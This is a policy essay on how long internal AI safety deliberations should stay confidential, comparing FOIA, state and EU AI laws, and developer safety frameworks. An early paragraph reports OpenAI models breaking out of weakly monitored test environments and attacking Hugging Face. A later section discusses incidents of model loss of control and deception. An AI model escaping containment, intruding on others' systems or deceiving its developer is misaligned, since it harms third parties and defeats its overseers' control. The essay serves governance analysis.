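# How long internal AI safety deliberations should stay confidential

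## What safety deliberations are and why they are kept confidential

Safety deliberations are the discussions AI developers and their regulators have, before acting, about whether a model is safe to train, use internally or release. They produce memos, emails, minutes, drafts and notes of dissent, very little of which the public sees at the time. Governments have had rules for decades about when outsiders may read such documents. No general rule of this kind applies to private companies, although their decisions about AI models may affect many people who have no say in those decisions.

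Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) has a new model ready. Two of its safety staff write a memo arguing that the safeguards against misuse are too weak. A colleague replies in writing that their tests exaggerate the danger. An advisory group reads both and recommends release with tighter monitoring. The chief executive releases the model without the tighter monitoring, and the company posts a page explaining why the model is safe. The case is invented, but the procedure resembles the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accepts or rejects them.

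A similar case occurred in 2026, when two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders know of the exchange because New York Times reporters saw the messages and described them in an article, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company takes all such reports seriously.

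### Four kinds of material

In the invented case, the company posts a page with its decision and stated reasons. A real example is OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026. OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments.

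Test results consist of the evaluations, their scores and the conditions under which staff obtained them. A developer can publish these without revealing who argued for what. The facts of an incident are a separate category, covering what a system did, to whom, when, and how people stopped it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of what had happened, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

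The rest is the deliberative record, meaning any document or recording of advice, argument, dissent or drafting that preceded the decision. In the invented case, this covers the warning memo, the reply, the group's recommendation and the discarded drafts of the public explanation. Anything OpenAI's staff and experts wrote to one another on the night of August 6 also counts as part of the deliberative record.

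Deliberation can be hard to separate from fact. Federal agencies in the United States may withhold internal advice under the deliberative process privilege, which protects opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. *Deliberative Process Privilege*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, collects cases in which courts had to draw that line. One court ordered an agency to release raw data on goshawk nests, although the agency feared that visitors would disturb the birds and spoil its study. Another let an agency withhold summaries that contained only facts, because staff had selected those facts from a much larger body of material and the selection showed what they thought important. An AI developer would face the same difficulty. A complete table of evaluation scores is a test result, but a memo that presents the six most alarming transcripts out of ten thousand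 is at least partly an argument, even if every transcript is genuine.

A record can also lose its protection after it is written. If an agency adopts a recommendation as its own position, the privilege no longer applies. One court reasoned that such adoption would encourage employees to contribute rather than deter them. The records that stay protected are therefore largely rejected advice. In the invented case, the chief executive rejected the call for tighter monitoring, so the recommendation stays in the deliberative record, and it is probably the document a critic would most want to read.

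### Who deliberates

Developers' safety advisory groups, such as OpenAI's, review the evidence on a model and recommend what to do, though OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. Some developers also give safety responsibilities to an individual officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had the task of approving relevant training and deployment decisions when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the written policies of twelve developers, eight of which described no such officer. Boards oversee both the groups and the officers. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, management briefs a board committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's full board can reverse a decision.

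In government, California state officials have to judge whether a large developer has broken its own published safety framework, for which it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Office receives such frameworks from developers that sign the EU code of practice, and has to assess them. National AI institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test models and must agree internally on what the results mean before they advise anyone.

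### Three reasons for protecting deliberation

American courts give three reasons for the privilege, and these apply fairly directly to AI. The reasons do not all hold for the same length of time, which matters a good deal for any rule on how long deliberations stay confidential.

The best-known reason for confidentiality is to protect frank advice. Courts have described its purpose as encouraging "open, frank discussions on matters of policy." The worry is mainly about how disclosure would affect future memos. A safety researcher who expects to see her words in a newspaper may soften them, or telephone instead of writing. The candour loss is the frankness lost when people expect publication, and its size is an empirical question. It is hard to say in the abstract how long protection is needed, because that depends on how long the author has reason to mind publication, which might be until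 the product ships, until she changes employers, or for her whole career.

However, people inside a company may fear their employer more than they fear the public. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who wrote that the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. Both statements appear in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whichever account is right, an employer can read its staff's memos on the day they write them, so closing the records to outsiders does not reduce their fear of the employer.

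Another reason for confidentiality is to avoid disclosing policy before it is settled. If the advisory group's recommendation had leaked a week before the release, customers and rivals might have acted on a plan that the chief executive then dropped. This reason loses most of its force once the decision is public, but not all of it, because some decisions are reopened. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its researchers had raised. If the company reconsiders, the old memos will again be relevant to a decision that has not been made.

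Courts also cite the risk of public confusion if people read reasons that "were not, in fact, ultimately the grounds" for what the agency did. A colleague's memo might urge release because a competitor is about to launch, and readers might take this for the company's motive even though the chief executive gave it no weight. This seems the weakest of the three arguments for confidentiality. Clearly labelling a draft does much to prevent the mistake, and in 2020 a federal court dismissed as speculation an agency's fear that recognisable drafts would cause confusion. The argument also assumes that the stated reasons were the real ones, and the deliberative record may be the best way to find out when they were not.

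### Trade secrets, security and privacy

None of these three reasons concerns the danger of the information itself. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American law that gives the public access to federal records, treats deliberations and dangerous information separately. It has nine public-records exemptions, which are provisions that let an authority refuse a request. According to *What is the ‘deliberative process’ privilege?* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2020), the deliberative process privilege falls under Exemption 5, while other exemptions cover classified information, certain law-enforcement records, and personnel and medical files.

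A single document can fall under several exemptions. On October 30, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's account of the refusal, lists the scheme's seven-page text, dated July 31, among those records. The office withheld the text under Exemption 1, which covers classified material; Exemption 3, which covers material protected by another statute; and Exemption 5. The Exemption 5 claim looks open to challenge if it rests on deliberation, since the deliberative process privilege does not cover final decisions and an official had reportedly said that the scheme was complete by August 1. But a requester who won that point would still not get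 the document, because the other two exemptions would still apply.

These other interests last for different lengths of time. A description of a software flaw is dangerous until engineers fix the flaw, which may take days. A training method is worth hiding until competitors have found it or something better. Instructions for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish, and an employee's medical details remain private long after interest in her opinion of a model has faded. If a single release date has to protect all of these interests, the longest-lasting one will determine it, and one sensitive paragraph will keep an otherwise harmless memo confidential. Redaction, the removal of passages before publication, lets an organization release a memo's argument while withholding the dangerous details.

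### What public authorities and private companies owe

Because a public authority uses powers lent to it by the public, the law requires it to account for how it uses them. Under FOIA, a person can request a record from a federal agency without being a party to any proceeding, and an agency that relies on the privilege must prove that the record is deliberative and predates the decision. Requests are often slow and sometimes yield little. Protect Democracy, the group that wanted the White House framework, filed its request on August 7, 2026, and by September 2 was suing to enforce it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The request was refused in full on October 30, but the refusal came with an index describing each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it, whereas an outsider who asks a company for its safety memos has no right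 even to a list of them.

A private company usually accounts for its decisions because a statute requires it to, because it has promised to, or because a legal proceeding forces it to. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet statutory requirements in California and the European Union. Promises can go further than statute. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, include the company's reasoning for going ahead with development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But a company can also rewrite its own promises. The public version history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists eight versions since September 2023, four of which took effect between February and May 2026. Some of the changes added oversight, including one that let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of the Risk Reports. Even so, a voluntary promise to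 open records in ten years would have to last through many revisions.

Legal proceedings can expose more of the deliberative record than either, but they do so erratically. In May 2026 the court in *Musk v. Altman* watched a video deposition in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Sam Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Companies do not publish such internal exchanges, and this one became public because two of OpenAI's founders had fallen out. Regulators can also compel companies to hand over documents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over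 safety incidents*, but giving documents to an investigator does not make them public.

When safety deliberations stay confidential, outsiders depend on leaks. Ayag reports in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say* that three anonymous employees told the Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date. The article also quotes a spokesperson who said the company "didn't cut corners". Readers had no document to check either claim against.

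It is debatable whether companies should owe more than this. Developers are not public officials, and their rivals would be eager to read their memos. But Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, possibly for the systems' entire service life, with risks that extend well beyond the company. It proposes selective disclosure, in which developers would share critical safety information with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. One can therefore accept its argument about risk without supporting full public disclosure.

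### Fixed periods and case-by-case review

A closed record can be opened under one of two rules, a fixed period or case-by-case review. Under a fixed period, the record opens automatically at a set time after a set event, whatever it contains. If that period were five years from launch, the two safety researchers in the invented case would know as they wrote their memo when it would become public, however embarrassing it might by then be to the chief executive. Under case-by-case review, someone decides for each record whether releasing it would do more harm than good. The reviewer might open the memo after a month or hold it for thirty years, and the researchers could not know in advance which.

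The starting event of a fixed confidentiality period needs as much care as its length. Release, the obvious choice, may be a bad one. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026 employees of the two companies were warning that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. If a company keeps such a model for its own use, a period that starts at release never begins. Counting from the date of the decision or of the record avoids this problem.

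The two rules can also be combined, as they are in American federal law. Since 2016, an agency invoking the deliberative process privilege has had to foresee actual harm from disclosure, judged case by case, and the privilege does not cover records that are at least 25 years old when requested. This limit is not quite a fixed period, because someone must still request the record and other exemptions can still apply. But it does limit how long the privilege can protect candour, so a federal official's 2026 memo about a frontier model can keep the privilege only until 2051. No such limit applies to a memo by a safety researcher at a private developer. The question is which of the two rules, or what mixture of them, should govern records like the researcher's, and how many years should pass before they open.

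## What AI laws and company policies now publish, withhold and keep

Three American states regulate what frontier developers publish about the safety of their models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of the duties in Illinois begin a year later. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice, and several developers have their own policies. None of the three state laws has a rule written for deliberative records, so a safety researcher's memo is subject to rules that legislators wrote for other documents or, often, to no rule.

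### What the public gets to read

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps it took to follow its framework.

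The framework has to cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The public therefore learns how a company decides, but not what anyone argued. In the invented case of the two researchers who warned about weak safeguards, the company could describe its advisory group in the framework, summarise its test results in the transparency report, and leave out the warning, the colleague's reply and the recommendation the chief executive rejected.

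New York and Illinois reuse most of this wording. New York goes slightly further by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 moved the law closer to California's. Illinois also requires developers to undergo a yearly outside audit and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

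The European rules require less publication and more reporting to officials. A developer can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each covered model, which includes their finished justification for going ahead but not the argument that led to it. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and they can remove sensitive commercial details.

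Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing more than any of these laws require. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. If it began using a sufficiently risky model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to delayed disclosure of deliberation, with a delay of months instead of decades. But the company writes this account afterwards, and the memos themselves stay confidential. GovAI found the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

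Anthropic's later review of its February 2026 report shows both the value of the promise and its limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found its February assessment had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed that month as "low", up from the "very low" it had published. The correction is to its credit, and outsiders would probably not have found the gap themselves. They still cannot tell whether anyone at Anthropic had raised the issue of these platforms before February. Staff comments on the February draft might settle that, but Anthropic has not promised to publish them.

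### Redactions and omissions

All three state laws let a developer redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Protecting frank advice is not one of the permitted reasons for redaction, so if a developer had to publish its researchers' memo, it could not black out a paragraph merely because the paragraph was candid. But the developer has to publish a summary rather than the memo itself, and the summary can leave out a disagreement altogether. Unlike a redaction, an omission gives readers nothing visible to ask about, and the developer does not have to explain it. The main constraint is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements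 about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Redactions under these laws have no expiry date either. If a developer removes a description of a security flaw in 2027 and fixes the flaw within a week, the California section never requires it to restore the passage. The five-year rule requires the developer to keep the removed text, presumably so that investigators can consult it, but gives the public no right to see it afterwards.

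Section 3.5 of Anthropic's policy sets out the company's own four grounds for redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is broader than California's because intellectual property includes "other confidential business information" and because the grounds "include but are not limited to" these four. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can notice if the public version misleads. This is a useful check, though they would be questioning their own employer's redactions.

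The state rules may not cover the redactions in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The duty to keep unredacted text applies to documents a developer publishes to comply with the statute, and Anthropic handles SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents. If a Risk Report counts as purely voluntary, only Anthropic's own rules govern its redactions, and the company can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the policy changes since the previous report.

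### What only an authority sees

Other documents go only to officials. Large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. The change matters for models that a company uses only internally, because the transparency report is required only when a model is released.

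Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The deadline is 24 hours in all three states if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. In the New York and Illinois texts, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident would qualify only if the harm was catastrophic as the statutes define it, or if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Many incidents that staff debate at length may therefore go unreported.

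The public cannot use a records request to obtain the documents that the state does receive. The companion section of SB 53, in the copy on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports, internal-use risk assessments, and reports from employees who use the law's whistleblower protections. It sets no end date for any of these exemptions. The employee reports are the closest of the three to a deliberative record. If one of the two researchers in the invented case sent her memo to the state attorney general as a whistleblower, the state could refuse every later request for it. Protecting her identity is a good reason to refuse while she is employed, but a weaker one after she has retired or told the story herself.

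An exemption lets an authority refuse a request but does not necessarily forbid it to publish. Officials in all three states may pass incident reports to other parts of government. The laws are stricter about internal-use assessments. Officials must restrict access to them, in California and Illinois to staff with "a specific need to know". The public gets yearly reports that combine the incidents and leave out the names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports may show that a certain kind of incident is becoming more common, but readers could not match an incident to a company or compare it with what that company was saying at the time.

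The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, has the longest list of exempt records. It includes California's three kinds, unredacted audit reports that the state holds, and the auditors' notes and working papers. The list also exempts employee reports made "under Section 30", which looks like a drafting error because section 30 covers how the Act relates to other laws and the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

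New York's text has a similar problem. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's print of the final bill, exempts internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California keeps that duty in the section its exemption cites, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty without updating the reference. Courts would probably read both clauses as the drafters intended, but someone seeking the records could argue otherwise.

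In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act (2024) requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The article protects trade secrets, investigations and security interests, among other things, and sets no date when confidentiality ends. It also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This deletion rule is a sensible way to protect companies' secrets, but it can leave little in the regulator's files for a future archive.

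### Arguments inside the company

The records that most resemble deliberation rarely reach a government authority. Under section 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic asks its staff to comment on each draft Risk Report, especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share their decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors.

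Under this procedure, a researcher who thinks the chief executive has overruled a sound objection knows that the board will see it. However, the board receives the comments after the decision, except where Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks other companies already create. In that case, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. The policy does not provide for publishing the comments or say how long the company must keep them.

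OpenAI made a more direct promise about record-keeping in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. It promised to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI also promised to publish its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. The internal promise is valuable because it creates a record of decisions that might otherwise be made in meetings without notes. But the framework sets no minimum time for keeping these records, and it covers only what passes through the advisory group. It would not cover the 2026 emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring, unless someone put those emails before the group.

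Other developers promise less. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* set neither a retention period for internal safety discussions nor a date for releasing them. xAI reserved the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property.

### The government's own deliberations

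The exemptions in the state AI laws cover documents that developers, their employees and their auditors send in, but do not mention what officials write in response. If a lawyer in the California attorney general's office writes a memo arguing that a developer has broken its framework, the memo falls under ordinary public-records law, including any protection that law gives to internal advice. The memo may be easier to obtain than the incident report it discusses, although the office would presumably black out anything taken from the report.

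The framework for the federal government's voluntary review of AI models remains secret. It was among the records that the White House refused to release. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish the frameworks they use to judge their own models. Developers that take part in the federal review presumably know its terms, but outsiders cannot check whether a developer that advertises its participation has agreed to anything demanding.

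The table sets the regimes side by side.

| Regime | Published | Grounds for redaction | Seen only by officials or insiders | Public right to request the closed records | Must be kept | End of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Incident reports; internal-use assessments; employee reports | No | Redacted text, 5 years | None set |
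| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As California | As California | Incident reports; internal-use assessments | No | Redacted text, 5 years | None set |
| Illinois Act (mostly from 2028) | As California, plus a redacted audit report | As California | As California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers | No | Redacted text, 5 years; audit report, deployment plus 5 years | None set |
| EU AI Act and Code | Summaries, where needed for systemic risk | Security of safeguards; commercial sensitivity | Full frameworks and model reports | Only under general EU access law | Model documentation, 10 years from market release | None in the Act; general law limits most refusals to 30 years |
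| Anthropic policy 3.4 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy; list not closed | Staff comments on drafts | No | No period | None set |
| OpenAI framework (2025) | Results and reasons for major releases | Safety, intellectual property and similar needs | Advisory group's reasoning | No | No period | None set |
| US review framework | Nothing | Withheld whole | Entire text | Request refused, October 2026 | Federal records rules | 25 years for the deliberative claim; others may last longer |

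### Does any regime set a release date?

None of the AI-specific rules in the table sets a date on which a deliberative record becomes public. General law does set outer limits for records in government hands. In the United States, the deliberative process privilege expires after 25 years. In the EU, under Regulation 1049/2001 on access to documents, most grounds for refusing a request expire after 30 years at the latest, though commercial interests and privacy can justify a longer refusal. An internal AI Office memo about a frontier model could therefore become available in the 2050s, if someone has kept it. The developer's own memos on the same model would have no outer limit.

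New proposals have so far focused on other issues. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier. Most of these would allow scrutiny of decisions before they are final, when it can still prevent harm, but would not necessarily preserve the records for anyone who wants to study those decisions later.

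### Retention periods that end too early

Current laws were not designed with later release of safety records in mind, so they can let a developer destroy a record before it is due to be released. For example, a developer might decide in February 2027 to release a model, put it on the market in March, and withdraw it two years later. If a law opened safety records ten years after the decision, they would be released in February 2037. Under the state laws, the developer could delete the redacted parts of its transparency report in March 2032. The Illinois rule for audit reports, which runs for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, would end in March 2034. Only the EU Code's retention period, ten years from market release, would last past February 2037, and only by a month.

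The dates in that example involve a guess, because the state laws require developers to keep unredacted text "for five years" without saying when the period starts. The natural reading is that it starts at publication, but a developer might count from the day it wrote the text. The Illinois audit rule refers to the deployment of "a frontier model", but a yearly audit covers the whole company, so it is unclear whether the period ends with the deployment of one model or of the last one on the market. The Act does not count a model as "deployed" if the company only uses it internally.

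The 2025 text of the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* required developers to keep their unredacted safety protocols and detailed test records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final Act repealed that text and adopted California's flat five years. If the five years run from release, the change cuts the period for a model in use for six years from eleven years to five. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power under the Act. The department might be able to specify when the five years start, though lengthening a period set by statute would be harder. The law firm also warns that the New York and California laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI. A successful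 challenge could end the retention duties along with the laws' other requirements.

The larger gap is in which documents the duties cover. SB 53's five-year rule applies to passages that a developer has cut from a document it had to publish. The researchers' memo was never part of such a document, so SB 53 does not require the company to keep it. The EU Code comes closer to covering the memo, with a ten-year rule for descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, but the Code gives no clear period for that and does not ask for the dissenting memos behind a decision. Other legal duties can fill part of the gap, since a company facing a lawsuit or a government demand for documents generally has to preserve what is relevant, but these duties depend on someone having already suspected a problem.

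This weakens enforcement of the laws as well as any later release. Suppose the company in the invented case announced that its safeguards were strong, and California accused it of making a misleading statement. The company could answer that it spoke in good faith. Whether it did depends largely on what its staff had told the chief executive, and the warning memo is the best evidence of that. An honest company would also want to keep the memo, because the colleague's reply, arguing that the tests exaggerated the danger, would support its defence.

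Copies held outside the developer are a poor substitute for its own records. Illinois officials receive the audit report after the developer has redacted it, and the developer can bar the auditor from keeping any of the developer's materials. European authorities must delete information they no longer need. The developer may therefore hold the only complete copy, and it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing release.

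Adding a release date to these laws without changing the retention rules could lead companies to destroy more records. At present a company has little reason to destroy an old safety memo, since nobody outside can demand it without a legal proceeding. If the memo were due to become public in ten years and the company could lawfully delete it after five, a cautious lawyer would recommend deleting it then. A release rule would need a retention duty that covers the record of the deliberations itself, starts no later than the decision, and continues until after the record becomes public.

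## How fixed confidentiality periods work

The date a record opens depends on the length of the fixed period, the event that starts it, the exceptions, who can extend it, and whether anyone has to ask for the record. Under two different ten-year rules, the same memo can open years apart, and under one of them it may never open.

### The parts of a fixed period

Suppose the two researchers in the invented case wrote their memo in January 2027, a month before the chief executive approved the model, and the company withdrew the model in March 2029. With a ten-year confidentiality period, the memo would open in January 2037 if the period ran from the date of the memo, in February 2037 if from the approval, and in March 2039 if from the withdrawal. The company could postpone the last date by keeping the old model available to a few customers.

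The length of the confidentiality period affects who and what is still around when it ends. Two years after the decision, the model would still be on the market and both researchers might still work for the company. After 25 years, a researcher who wrote the memo at 35 would be 60, and the company might no longer exist.

The wording of an exception can determine whether any of the memo is released. If the exception covered whole documents rather than only dangerous passages, one paragraph on how to get around the safeguards would keep the entire memo confidential, possibly forever if the exception had no end date of its own.

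A fixed confidentiality period can become indefinite if the company is able to extend it. If the company's own lawyers could postpone release by declaring it harmful, they would have a reason to do so whenever a document embarrassed their employer. It would be better for an outside body to decide, particularly if each extension expired after a year or two and the company had to apply again.

The rule also has to specify how the memo becomes public. The company might have to post it in February 2037 without being asked, or it might only lose its right to refuse a request. If it only loses that right, someone outside the company has to know or guess that the memo exists in order to request it.

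### The 25-year limit on agency deliberations

The FOIA Improvement Act, which President Barack Obama signed on June 30, 2016, set a 25-year limit on the deliberative process privilege. Until then, the privilege had no time limit in FOIA requests. Critics nicknamed the exemption "withhold it because you want to", according to *President Obama Signs Freedom of Information Act Improvements Into Law* (Blanton, Jones and Harper, 2016). The journalist Fred Kaplan wrote that an agency could justify keeping a document secret "for all eternity" (excerpted in Schmidt, *FOIA News*).

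The 25 years run from the record's creation to the date of the request, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the government's site for official publications. A request made in October 2051 for a memo written in November 2026 would therefore be a month too early. On the statute's wording, the agency could still refuse that request in 2053, and the requester would have to file a new one. The Department of Justice's *OIP Summary of the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016* adds that the limit applies only to requests made after June 30, 2016.

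The 25-year limit applies only to the deliberative process privilege. Exemption 5 also covers other privileges, including those for legal advice and for communications with the president. In November 2026 the Justice Department refused to release a memo on whether President Donald Trump could accept a jumbo jet from Qatar. It claimed the presidential communications, attorney-client and deliberative process privileges, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. When the limit takes effect for this memo, in about 2050, it will defeat only the deliberative process claim.

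The remaining exemptions can keep a record closed well past 25 years. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Oct 4 2022* (2022) summarises a case about a memo that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency drafted in 1989. The court let the CIA withhold the entire memo under the exemptions for classified and statutorily protected material. The memo was about 33 years old, and the State Department had already published a transcription with only minor redactions.

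The limit was still in force in 2026. The Food and Drug Administration's rule on internal memos, *Inter- or intra-agency memoranda or letters*, repeated it in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations checked that February.

### The CIA's history of the Bay of Pigs

The limit's first well-known test involved a draft volume of the CIA's official history of the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which about 1,400 CIA-backed Cuban exiles failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. Jack Pfeiffer, a CIA staff historian, began drafting the history in 1973, and it grew to five volumes. He submitted the fifth, about the agency's internal investigation of the failure, on April 18, 1984. His superiors rejected it at the first stage of review, and the CIA never produced a final version.

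The National Security Archive, a private research institute that collects and publishes government records, asked the CIA for Volume V in 2005 and sued for it in April 2011. The CIA released other volumes but argued that Volume V was a draft and therefore deliberative. District Judge Gladys Kessler agreed in May 2012. The National Security Archive (2012) complained that her ruling would keep the volume secret "in perpetuity".

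The appeals court in Washington upheld the ruling by two votes to one on May 20, 2014, when the draft was 30 years old. The archive had argued that any need to protect the draft had faded with time. In the majority opinion in *National Security Archive v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Brett Kavanaugh (2014) replied that Congress had put no time limit in Exemption 5 and that judges could not invent one. Judge Judith Rogers dissented, pointing out that the CIA had released Volume IV as a draft in 1987. That release was hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that releasing any unfinished history would discourage frank discussion among its historians.

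Two years later Congress added the missing limit. David Barrett, a political scientist at Villanova University who had already asked for the volume twice, filed a third request on July 1, 2016, the first day the new law could help him. He sued on August 8 after an unsatisfactory reply. The CIA approved the volume for release the next day, according to the Miami Herald's *Unveiled CIA report reveals internal warfare over blame for Bay of Pigs*, and posted it online on October 31. In a letter quoted in the National Security Archive's *CIA Releases Controversial Bay of Pigs History* (2016), the agency's chief historian, David Robarge, attributed the release to the change in the law. Barrett's lawsuit may have affected the timing, but lawsuits had failed before the law changed.

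The volume contained no great secrets. In it, Pfeiffer attacked a report by the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, that had mainly blamed the agency for the failed invasion. Pfeiffer instead blamed President John F. Kennedy for cancelling an airstrike. The CIA said in a cover note that the draft had poor scholarship and a "polemical tone". Barrett told Aftergood (2016, *CIA Releases Draft History of Bay of Pigs*) that it was "not quite earth-shaking history" and that the real story was how much the CIA had spent to withhold it.

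Pfeiffer finished the volume 23 years after the invasion, so the choice of starting event made a large difference. A 25-year period counted from the record ended in April 2009. Counted from the invasion, it would have ended in 1986, two years after he submitted the draft. Even if the 2016 limit had existed in 2005, the archive's request would have failed, because the draft was only 21 years old. An AI developer's review of an old incident would raise the same problem. If staff review a 2027 incident in 2035, a period counted from the record keeps the review closed eight years longer than the 2027 memos it discusses.

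The volume could also have contained much less. Kirkpatrick had ordered his team to destroy its working papers, and Pfeiffer could use them only because he found a nearly complete set elsewhere in 1981. If every copy had been destroyed, a release date could not have made them public.

### Whether confidential advice should have an end date

Kavanaugh did more than apply the statute. He also argued that a privilege meant to encourage frank advice should generally last for ever. A writer needs a strong assurance of confidentiality at the time of writing, he reasoned, and an official who knows that the protection will "evaporate" may hold back. He added that later release could unfairly embarrass people who had relied on that assurance. (He cited the Constitutional Convention of 1787, whose records stayed secret for more than 30 years.)

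Kavanaugh's argument about assurance counts more against short periods than against fixed ones. An official whose memo will open in 25 years has less protection than one whose memo will never open, but knows exactly how long it will last. Kavanaugh also quoted the Supreme Court's remark that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all", which is a better argument against case-by-case review than against a known date. The convention's records did eventually open, so they are a precedent for long secrecy but not for permanent secrecy.

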